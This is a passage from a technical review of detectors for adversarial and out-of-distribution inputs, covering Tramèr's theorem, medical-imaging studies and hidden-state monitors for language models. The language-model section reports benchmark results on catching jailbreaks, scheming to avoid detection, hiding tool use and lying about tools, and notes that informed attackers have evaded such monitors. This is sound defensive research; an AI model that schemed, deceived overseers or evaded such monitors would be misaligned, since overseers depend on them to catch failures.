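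The benefit of better training outliers varies by dataset. In tests where one CIFAR-10 class was normal and the rest were outliers, training with generated images gave an AUROC of 70.2% under attack, and training with ordinary ImageNet photographs gave 69.3%. For handwritten digits, which ImageNet photographs do not resemble, generated images gave 94.6% and the photographs gave 42.8%. In a test of detecting defects in industrial products, RODEO reached only 14.9% under attack. Robust training therefore depends on anticipating the outliers, as does tuning the original Mahalanobis detector.

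### The case for using detectors anyway

Most of these tests assume an attacker with complete knowledge, but many real attackers know less. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker needs information about the training data to compute the class means and covariance matrix, and they do not consider it a mild assumption that the attacker has it. An attacker without access to the network may have to build images against a different network, and those images may not work on the target.

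Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD on images altered to fool other detectors. Its AUROC stayed between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% when the attack targeted ATD directly. They used a simple one-step attack, reasoning that such attacks transfer better. ATD was trained to resist attacks, so the result does not show that an ordinary Mahalanobis detector would do as well.

Detection can also make it harder for an attacker to learn about a classifier. Miller and colleagues discuss attackers who copy a hidden classifier by sending it thousands of inputs and recording its outputs. If the inputs are random, most look nothing like normal data, and a detector can flag them before the copy is complete. Miller and colleagues note that attackers who have some realistic images can avoid sending such unusual inputs, but argue that a detector might still pick up the pattern.

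Another argument is that a system or its operator can respond to an alarm without working out the correct label. An operator can block the sender or ask a person to decide. A car can slow down and pull over, and a hospital can repeat a suspicious scan instead of diagnosing from it. If the attacker supplied the image and only the attacker receives the answer, a correct label has no value to anyone else.

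Miller and colleagues also expect that an image that must fool the classifier, pass the detector and look unchanged to people will be harder to make than one that must only fool the classifier. This is reasonable in principle, since each extra condition rules out some images. But the added difficulty has to be measured, and in Borji's experiment it was close to zero, because the adaptive images kept their labels just as reliably and were altered just as much.

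A defence that relies on secrecy is fragile. Borji's attacker needed to know only the type of detector, which an attacker can guess from the published literature. Many engineers also fine-tune public networks, so outsiders may know the features approximately even if they never see the final classifier. Miller and colleagues say that their detector does not rely on being secret, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows everything is hard to stop. The case for a detector is stronger when the classifier and its training data are private, access is limited, and someone acts on the alarms.

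## A proof that links detecting attacks to resisting them

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to judge claims of robustness without running an attack. It proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to a budget ε could use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under every attack up to ε/2. Such classifiers have been very hard to build. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known, either the detector is a major advance or its tests were too weak.

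### How the theorem counts failures

The theorem compares an ordinary classifier with one that also has a detector and so can reject an input instead of labelling it. Let x be a normal input with correct label y, and let d measure the distance between inputs.

- The **robust risk** of a classifier at budget ε is the share of normal inputs x for which at least one input within distance ε of x, including x itself, gets a label other than y.
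- The **robust risk with detection** is the share of normal inputs x for which the system fails to label x itself as y, or gives a wrong label to at least one input within distance ε. Rejecting an altered input is not a failure, but rejecting x is.

The last condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk.

Tramèr's theorem starts with a detector that has an ordinary error rate of α and a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. It shows how to use this detector to build a classifier whose ordinary error rate is at most α and whose robust risk is at most β at budget ε/2.

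### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs its label.
3. If there is no such input, it outputs a random label.

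Suppose inputs are single numbers and ε is 1. The detector labels everything up to 0.2 "cat", rejects everything between 0.2 and 1.1, and labels everything from 1.1 upwards "dog". A normal cat lies at 0. If an attacker moves it to 0.5, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 1, finds only inputs labelled "cat", and outputs the correct label. If the attacker moves it to 0.8, the detector also rejects it, but the classifier searches from 0.3 to 1.3 and finds only inputs labelled "dog". The classifier therefore withstands only half the change that the detector does.

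To prove the theorem, suppose the classifier gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of a normal input x. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector itself gave x̂ the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector has failed on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector has given a wrong label to an input within ε of x, so it has failed on x.
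- The search found no accepted input. But x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must have rejected x, which also counts as a failure.

Whenever the classifier fails on a normal input at budget ε/2, the detector also fails on that input at budget ε. The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 therefore cannot be higher than the detector's at ε.

Tramèr compares the theorem to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. One or two errors always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. If 000 arrives as 011, the nearest valid message is 111, which is wrong. In the theorem, normal inputs correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to transmission errors.

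The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values has up to nine options, which gives about 10^2,931 images to check. A faster search guided by gradients might miss the accepted inputs, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse turns a classifier with robust risk β at budget ε/2 into a detector. The detector labels an input x̂ with the classifier, then searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that gets a different label, and rejects x̂ if it finds one. The detector's robust risk with detection at budget ε is at most β.

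The proof uses the point halfway between x and x̂. If the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label, the classifier gives that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂, including the halfway point. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust within that distance of x. For the usual pixel norms, the average of the two images is such a point. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but under some metrics a halfway point doesn't always exist. If distance is the number of changed pixels, for example, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel.

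The converse has a drawback that the main theorem does not, because its detector also rejects normal images near a boundary between classes. The detector's guaranteed accuracy on unaltered images is only the classifier's robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, so the converse would turn it into a detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists the best classifiers of this type at about 64% for 8/255 and 88.5% on unaltered images. A reject option could therefore add about 15 points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but it could lower accuracy on unaltered images by up to nearly ten points and would require an impractical search.

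The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have a high robust risk at some budget ε. A detector with the same ordinary accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at budget 2ε, since otherwise the construction would yield a classifier that breaks the limit. Tramèr's text gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε. Limits on what can be computed efficiently do not extend to detectors, because the construction does not account for computing time.

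### Using the theorem to check claims

Few papers on detectors report robust risk with detection, but it can't exceed the sum of three rates that many do report:

robust risk with detection ≤ normal inputs rejected + attacks missed + ordinary classification errors

The sum may count the same image twice, so the true risk can be lower. For the p-value detector of Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5% against attacks with an L2 size of up to 4. They add up to 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier must then exist with at least that robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

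Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks, so the gap suggests that those attacks were too weak. Their budget of 8.9 for handwritten digits was even less plausible, because it was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 1 with a real 7, which no detector could recognise as an attack. Tsipras and colleagues note that L2 changes of 4 on digits and 4.7 on CIFAR-10 are large enough to change what an image shows.

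Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues and the two detectors they compared it with. The table gives some of the results. The last column is the robust accuracy of the best classifier that Tramèr used for comparison:

| Detector | Data | Detector's budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
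| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 (L2) | At least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | At least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | At least 75% | 30% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | At least 81% | 59% |

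Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than the best one known. The exceptions were a statistical test by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), which implied 66% when the best known classifier had 79%, and an ImageNet detector by Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), which implied 30% when the best had 55%. The share could differ among all detectors, because Tramèr chose these partly for how easily their results could be converted and left out papers that gave only an AUROC.

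Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. The implied accuracies therefore rest on the assumption that no attack could be stronger than those tested, which the papers did not always claim. For the Mahalanobis detector, the implied accuracy would be 81% if no attack within 20/255 could do better than those in the 2018 tests.

### Why a slow classifier would still be surprising

One objection is that the implied classifier's existence is perhaps unsurprising, because it is impractically slow and robust classification might be easy with unlimited computing time.

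Tramèr replies that a lack of data appears to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is achieving this on new images. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and it uses extra computation only when labelling an input, which is probably less useful than unlimited computation during training. Tramèr acknowledges that none of this proves that a slow, highly robust classifier is impossible.

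Later work shows that more computing power helps, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on varying numbers of computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. Their best model, trained on 300 million images, reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, three points above the previous record. They estimated from the trend across models that matching humans would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

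They also found that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation was used. People reached about the same level in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The 81% implied for the Mahalanobis detector is below this level, so it is not obviously impossible, although it is for a slightly larger budget.

### Whether newer classifiers have caught up

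Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the implied accuracies may no longer be remarkable. Published records rarely use exactly the same budgets, but a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. A model's record at a smaller budget is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy at a larger one.

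For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model in *RobustBench*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% for a transformer. Neither model can exceed 75% at the larger budget of 10/255, so both are below the 81% implied for the Mahalanobis detector. Their accuracy at 10/255 is probably several points lower than at 8/255. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 47.0% at 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255.

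The gap has narrowed enough that the details of the estimate matter. Tramèr gives only the total for the Mahalanobis detector, a robust accuracy of 81%. If the detector rejected 5% of normal images and the classifier had the 6.3% error rate of the 2018 ResNet, that total implies that the detector missed about 8% of attacks. Lee and colleagues mostly reported AUROCs for attacks, which aren't enough to calculate that rate. A miss rate of 14% would lower the implied accuracy to 75%, equal to the record, and a miss rate of about 30% would lower it to 59%, the figure in Tramèr's survey.

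The record robust accuracies against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are 85.0% in *RobustBench* and 86.1% by Wu and colleagues, both at a budget of 0.5. Neither source gives a result at 2, the budget relevant to Raghuram and colleagues' detector. Tramèr's comparison classifier reached only 10% at 2, although the best model in its family without extra data reaches 80.4% at 0.5. A gain of five or six points at 0.5 is unlikely to correspond to the 46-point gain needed at 2.

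At least one comparison on ImageNet has changed. A detector by Ma and Liu (2019) implied a robust accuracy of 68% at 1/255, when the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 55%. The leading ImageNet model in *RobustBench* now has 59.7% at 4/255 and 78.6% on unaltered images, so its accuracy at 1/255 lies between the two, and 68% is no longer clearly beyond what classifiers can do. The check therefore no longer gives a strong reason to doubt Ma and Liu's detector, though it doesn't show that the detector works.

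Even a large gap does not prove that a detector is broken. Proving that requires a successful attack, which researchers later found for many of the detectors in the survey. Passing the check is not evidence of robustness either, because a modest claim can also rest on weak attacks.

### Detectors with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof for individual inputs that no change within the budget can defeat it. Its results therefore do not depend on the strength of any attack, which allows a cleaner comparison between detectors and classifiers.

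Tramèr compared a certified classifier by H. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), both for CIFAR-10:

| Classifier's budget | Classifier's certified accuracy | Detector's budget | Detector's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The converse would turn the classifier into a slow detector with the accuracies in the second column at twice the budget. The actual detector comes within two points of those accuracies and is fast enough to run. The theorem doesn't require such a close match, since spending more time on the proofs might be enough to improve a certified classifier. Two pairs of figures on one dataset are limited evidence, but they fit the idea that a reject option roughly doubles the budget a classifier can withstand.

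Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too expensive to deploy and propose a faster way to certify detection. They use the margin q, which is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. They also need the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much its scores can change per unit of change in the input. For L2 attacks, the gap between two scores can change by at most √2 · L · ε. A successful attack first has to use up the correct class's lead, and only what remains can build a lead for the wrong class:

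q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The detector receives only x̂, not the original x, but q(x) is never negative. If the detector flags every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε, it catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, it flags inputs with margins up to about 0.14.

However, many normal images also have small margins, so the detector rejects them too. On SortNet, a type of network whose design guarantees L = 1, it rejected 10.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. These budgets are small, since changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7.

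Counting failures as Tramèr does would roughly halve the margin needed. Suppose the detector flags only margins up to half of √2 · L · ε. If it accepts a normal image x, then q(x) is more than half of that limit, which leaves less than half for q(x̂), so the detector still flags every successful attack on x. It could miss only attacks on normal images that it rejects. At a budget of 1.0, this rule would reject 58.5% of normal images instead of 95.0%. The same factor of two appears in Tramèr's theorem.

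Most networks have no known Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate one near each input. The guarantee then holds only where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1, one version of the detector flagged all the attacks in the main test but also rejected 29.5% of normal images. The guarantee covered 76.4% of the attacks.

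Making the classifier more robust reduced these false alarms. At a budget of 0.5, another version of the detector rejected 93.6% of normal images with the ordinary network but 32.2% after adversarial training, and it still caught at least 99% of attacks. This is consistent with the converse, which implies that a more robust classifier makes a better detector possible.

### Attacks and inputs outside the theorem

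The theorem applies only if the size of a change is a true metric, because the proof relies on the triangle inequality. The L2 and L∞ norms qualify, but the usual measure for adversarial patches does not. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small area as much as they like, and the attack's size is the number of pixels in that area. Suppose one 5 × 5 patch covers the top left corner of a 32 × 32 image and a second covers the bottom right. Each has a size of 25, but a single rectangular patch covering both would need all 1,024 pixels. The combined change is therefore larger than the sum of the two separate changes, which violates the triangle inequality, so the second case of the proof fails.

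The theorem also doesn't cover natural OOD inputs. Both kinds of robust risk are defined over changes to a normal input that has a correct label. An outlier has no correct label, so detecting it does not yield a way to classify it, even if an attacker has altered it to get past the detector. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt the Mahalanobis detector's results on ordinary outliers.

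## Reports from medical imaging and language models

Tramèr's theorem covers only attacks, so evidence about natural outliers has to come from testing detectors on them. Medical archives contain many such outliers, including rare diseases and badly prepared slides. All the medical studies below are retrospective: researchers ran detectors on stored images whose contents they already knew. None measured the effect on patients or on a clinic's daily work. The main language-model results also come from prepared test sets, not live traffic.

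### Which layer to use on chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, looked for the best layer at which to compute the score. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using only X-rays that showed no medical devices. In one test, the outliers were scans with a pacemaker. In another, they trained the network only on men and used women's scans as outliers. These are the AUROCs:

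| Method | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| ODIN, tuned on the outliers | 66.1% | 60.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers with equal weight | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| The same, without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer, chosen using the outliers | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Researchers most often compute the score at the last hidden layer, but there it did worse than softmax confidence. Leaving that layer out of the sum raised the AUROC by six or seven points. The best layer also depended on the outlier. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial marks to the scans, the layer weights that best detected a grey square made a white ring harder to detect, and vice versa.

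They therefore propose using four detectors at different depths and flagging a scan if any of them does. With both kinds of outlier in the test, this reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal scans accepted and the share of outliers flagged. They chose the thresholds using the outliers themselves, so the result is an upper bound.

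It is debatable whether a detector should flag women's scans, since the network's two labels still apply to them. A flag is a useful warning if nobody has tested the network on women, but training the network on women's scans would be better than sending half the patients for review.

### Lesions and unfamiliar tissue on pathology slides

In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the score to look for signs of drug damage in mouse livers. Their dataset has 742 scanned slides from 44 earlier animal studies, and the test slides came from studies not used for training. A vision transformer first labels each pixel as healthy or as one of eight known kinds of lesion. The detector then scales the pixel's features to equal length, measures their distance to the mean of the predicted class, and marks the pixel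 as unknown if the distance is too large.

The system labelled 0.16% of abnormal pixels as healthy, averaged over the kinds of abnormality, and 0.35% of healthy pixels as abnormal. The abnormal pixels included two kinds that it was not trained on, dying single cells and faults in slide preparation. It labelled 0.1% of those pixels as healthy, compared with 30% for a detector based on softmax confidence.

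Distances varied greatly between classes, so Graf and colleagues gave each class its own threshold. With a single threshold, the detector marked 28.1% of known lesion pixels as unknown, and separate thresholds cut this to 3.6%. But the share of unseen abnormalities that the system classified as known lesions rose from 0.7% to 10.5%. They still preferred separate thresholds because known lesions are likely to occur more often than unseen ones.

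The evidence on unseen abnormalities is thin because it comes from only 78 annotated areas. Even a low error rate per pixel can produce false alarms on almost every healthy slide. At a rate of 0.35%, a slide with 100 million healthy pixels would have 350,000 of them. A pathologist who inspected the alarms on six slides from untreated animals found that most lay at tissue edges or covered less than a cell nucleus, so software could filter them out. The detector also flagged healthy cells that contained little glycogen, a stored sugar, because most of the training tissue was rich in it. Graf and colleagues expect the system to save pathologists time, but have not yet measured this.

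In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a detector could identify when an entire slide was out of distribution for a classifier that distinguished the two most common types of lung cancer. They tested 40 existing detectors and their own, ZIO, on more than 14,700 human slides from five public collections.

ZIO uses pathology models trained on both images and text. For each class, it averages the features of one example slide with the features of phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". A new slide's score is its highest similarity to any of these averages. The table gives AUROCs. A slide-level model produces one feature vector for the whole slide, while a patch-level model produces one for each small square of the slide.

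| Outliers | Mahalanobis, slide-level | ZIO, slide-level | Mahalanobis, patch-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 94.9% | 98.9% | 73.8% |
| Colon cancer | 94.9% | 98.8% | 84.1% |
| Breast cancer | 93.6% | 95.5% | 71.3% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 91.1% | 96.6% | 61.8% |
| Rare lung cancers | 79.7% | 87.0% | Not reported |
| Harmless lung conditions that resemble cancer | 74.4% | 97.3% | Not reported |

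The slide-level Mahalanobis score beat softmax confidence by 10 to 17 points on the four cancers from other organs. It did much worse on other lung tissue, which a lung-cancer classifier is more likely to receive by mistake. Even for pancreatic cancer, it wrongly accepted 51% of outliers at a true positive rate of 95%.

The comparison with ZIO varies the features as well as the scoring formula. Kahya and colleagues trained a small ResNet on top of the pathology model's features and ran the existing detectors on that network, while ZIO used the original features. Training the ResNet to separate two cancers may have removed information about everything else. The results therefore do not show how well a Mahalanobis distance on the original features would have done.

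### Attacks on medical images

In an early medical test of attack detection, the Mahalanobis score outperformed local intrinsic dimensionality. Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, attacked classifiers that detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. With a ResNet-18 and a TPR of 95%, the Mahalanobis detector caught 98.9% of Carlini-Wagner images and 76.2% of DeepFool images, while local intrinsic dimensionality caught 73.1% and 63.6%. The attacks were fixed, as in the 2018 tests.

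*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports that a simpler test did better than the Mahalanobis detector on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. The test adds faint random noise to an image and measures how far the classifier's output moves. Noise barely affects the output for most clean images, but it can disrupt the pattern an attacker has computed. The test flags an image if its output shifts more than twice as far as is typical for clean images. If the typical shift is 0.05, the threshold is 0.1, so the test would flag an attacked X-ray whose disease probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.7.

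Across three networks, three datasets and four fixed attacks, the noise test caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The paper states that the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate and raised more false alarms on every network, but gives no figures for it.

The test conditions also suited the noise method. The main results include only successful attacks on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. With all the test images included, the detection rate on one network was 86.1%. Each attack also stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves the image close to the boundary between classes, where a little noise can push it back. An attack that continued further might be harder to detect this way. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska consider the method difficult to evade, but they did not test an attack designed to evade it.

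### Scoring a language model's hidden states

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. In most chatbots, a token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Monitors often use that vector as the features.

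For language models, the calculation is the same as for images, but uses hidden states from normal conversations instead of image features. Normal conversations have no natural set of classes, so a single mean often replaces the class means, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's marginal score.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether Mahalanobis distance helps to catch unforeseen misbehaviour by a chatbot. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models may have been trained on most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, measures how many conversations of those seven kinds a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar, safe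 ones.

They added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score with a weight λ, and chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This needs no examples of the seven unseen kinds. The table gives the share flagged:

| Unseen failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
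| Lying about a missing or failed software tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The distance helped with every kind of failure, but for three kinds the monitor still missed more than 90% of failures. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's hidden states lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a network trained on cats, trucks and aeroplanes failed to detect dogs.

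*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a benchmark, MAAD, in which Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was the strongest baseline overall across seven failure modes. This description closely matches MOOD and may refer to the same work, so it should not count as independent support.

### Harmless text in an unfamiliar language

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. A version that used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, flagged only 10.9%. The perplexity version did catch 43.1% of the unseen failures, 1.7 percentage points fewer than the Mahalanobis version.

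Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance lowered the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and did not change detection of the seven failures. The formula for the distance may explain why so few examples can be enough. Suppose normal conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili ones lie 100 units away, so their squared distance is 10,000. If 20 of 40,000 fitting examples are in Swahili, the variance along that direction rises to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 100² = 6, and the squared distance falls to about 1,670.

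With the correction, a harmful conversation in Swahili would also no longer stand out because of its language, so catching it would depend more on the guard model, which was trained on English examples. The benchmark did not measure this drawback.

A detector can avoid this problem with unfamiliar languages. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly et al., 2026) reports that a monitor trained only on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages without retraining. Performance in a new language therefore depends largely on whether the features represent a text's meaning or its language.

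Not every change in a model's behaviour produces unusual hidden states. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests models trained to behave differently when a prompt involves "Bob" instead of "Alice". The researchers fitted detectors to trusted prompts and measured how well they separated "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts. Detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that two ways of modelling the hidden states, both more complex than the Mahalanobis distance, did about as well as it did. The update concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

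### Comparing normal and malicious inputs

A contrastive score reduces false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs by also using examples of attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applies this to models that accept both images and text. The researchers take the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, where safe and malicious prompts are easiest to separate. A small trained network reduces its roughly 4,096 numbers to 256. They then fit a separate Gaussian to each dataset of benign or malicious prompts and compute

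s(x) = distance to the nearest benign dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset

Distance here means the unsquared Mahalanobis distance. A harmless medical question might be 40 units from the nearest benign dataset and 45 from the nearest malicious one. A detector that measures only distance from benign data could flag it, but its contrastive score is 40 − 45 = −5, which suggests it is benign. A jailbreak at distances of 20 and 8 scores 20 − 8 = +12.

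In tests that included a type of attack absent from training, the detector's average AUROC was 98.6% for the model LLaVA and 98.1% for the model Qwen. But at the thresholds chosen during training, it flagged an average of 15% of benign inputs for LLaVA and 24% for Qwen. It also failed to detect attacks spread over several turns of a conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of them. *SALLIE* (2026), a later detector, uses a simpler combination of layers.

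The high AUROC does not show that a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, would still catch most attacks, although the researchers suggest that it does. Suppose 1.4% of benign inputs scored as more suspicious than every attack, and the rest as less suspicious than any attack. The AUROC would be 98.6%, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 1% would catch no attacks. An engineer would have to measure the detection rate at the intended threshold directly.

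Informed attackers have evaded monitors based on hidden states, so detection rates on prepared attacks may not hold against them.

### What a flag costs

The tests above use a much higher share of abnormal inputs than most systems receive. The jailbreak test, for example, had equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts. Suppose instead that 100 of 100,000 inputs are abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 abnormal inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags are correct.

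Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few abnormal inputs. The table assumes that the detector still catches 95 of the 100, although a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 195 | 49% |

Even the first detector could be useful. At two minutes per input, a person would need about 170 hours to review the 5,090 flagged inputs, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 95 abnormal inputs could do.

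These figures assume that normal inputs continue to resemble the data used to set the threshold. One monitor in Feng and colleagues' test flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations. If 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs were such conversations, that monitor would raise 984 false alarms on them, roughly doubling the total expected at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing the hidden states of many prompts together, to supplement monitors that check one interaction at a time. Attacks are a small share of traffic, which makes them harder to detect this way, as Zhou and colleagues found with images. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, most random batches of 50 contain none. Grouping inputs by sender could help if a few accounts send most of the attacks.

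### What happens after a flag

Flagging an input doesn't produce a correct answer for it, so someone has to decide in advance what the system will do instead of using its usual output.

Human review works if the reviewer has enough knowledge and time. Graf and colleagues envisage pathologists inspecting flagged tissue closely and checking the rest quickly. Reviewers can also identify harmless inputs to add to the detector's reference data, as in the Swahili test. But if nearly all flags are false, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking carefully.

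A fallback model can answer immediately, but it needs to suit the input better than the first model does. A second classifier trained on the same two lung cancers would also have no correct label for a third disease. An engineer therefore has to test the fallback on flagged inputs, because its average accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it handles flagged ones.

Refusing the input is the simplest response, and it is appropriate when giving no answer is safe. A chatbot can decline a suspicious request with little inconvenience to most users, but a hospital that rejects a scan still has to diagnose the patient.

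Each response also gives an attacker a way to deny service. If the system refuses every flagged input, an attacker who can make legitimate inputs look abnormal can block them. If people review the flags, an attacker can delay the review of real threats by sending thousands of strange but harmless inputs. With enough staff for 5,090 flags a day, another 5,000 would leave about half the flags unreviewed. Limiting how many flagged inputs one sender can submit would help, and so would a separate queue for urgent cases. The operator also needs a plan for when the queue is full, because accepting everything would let attacks through and refusing everything would shut the service down.
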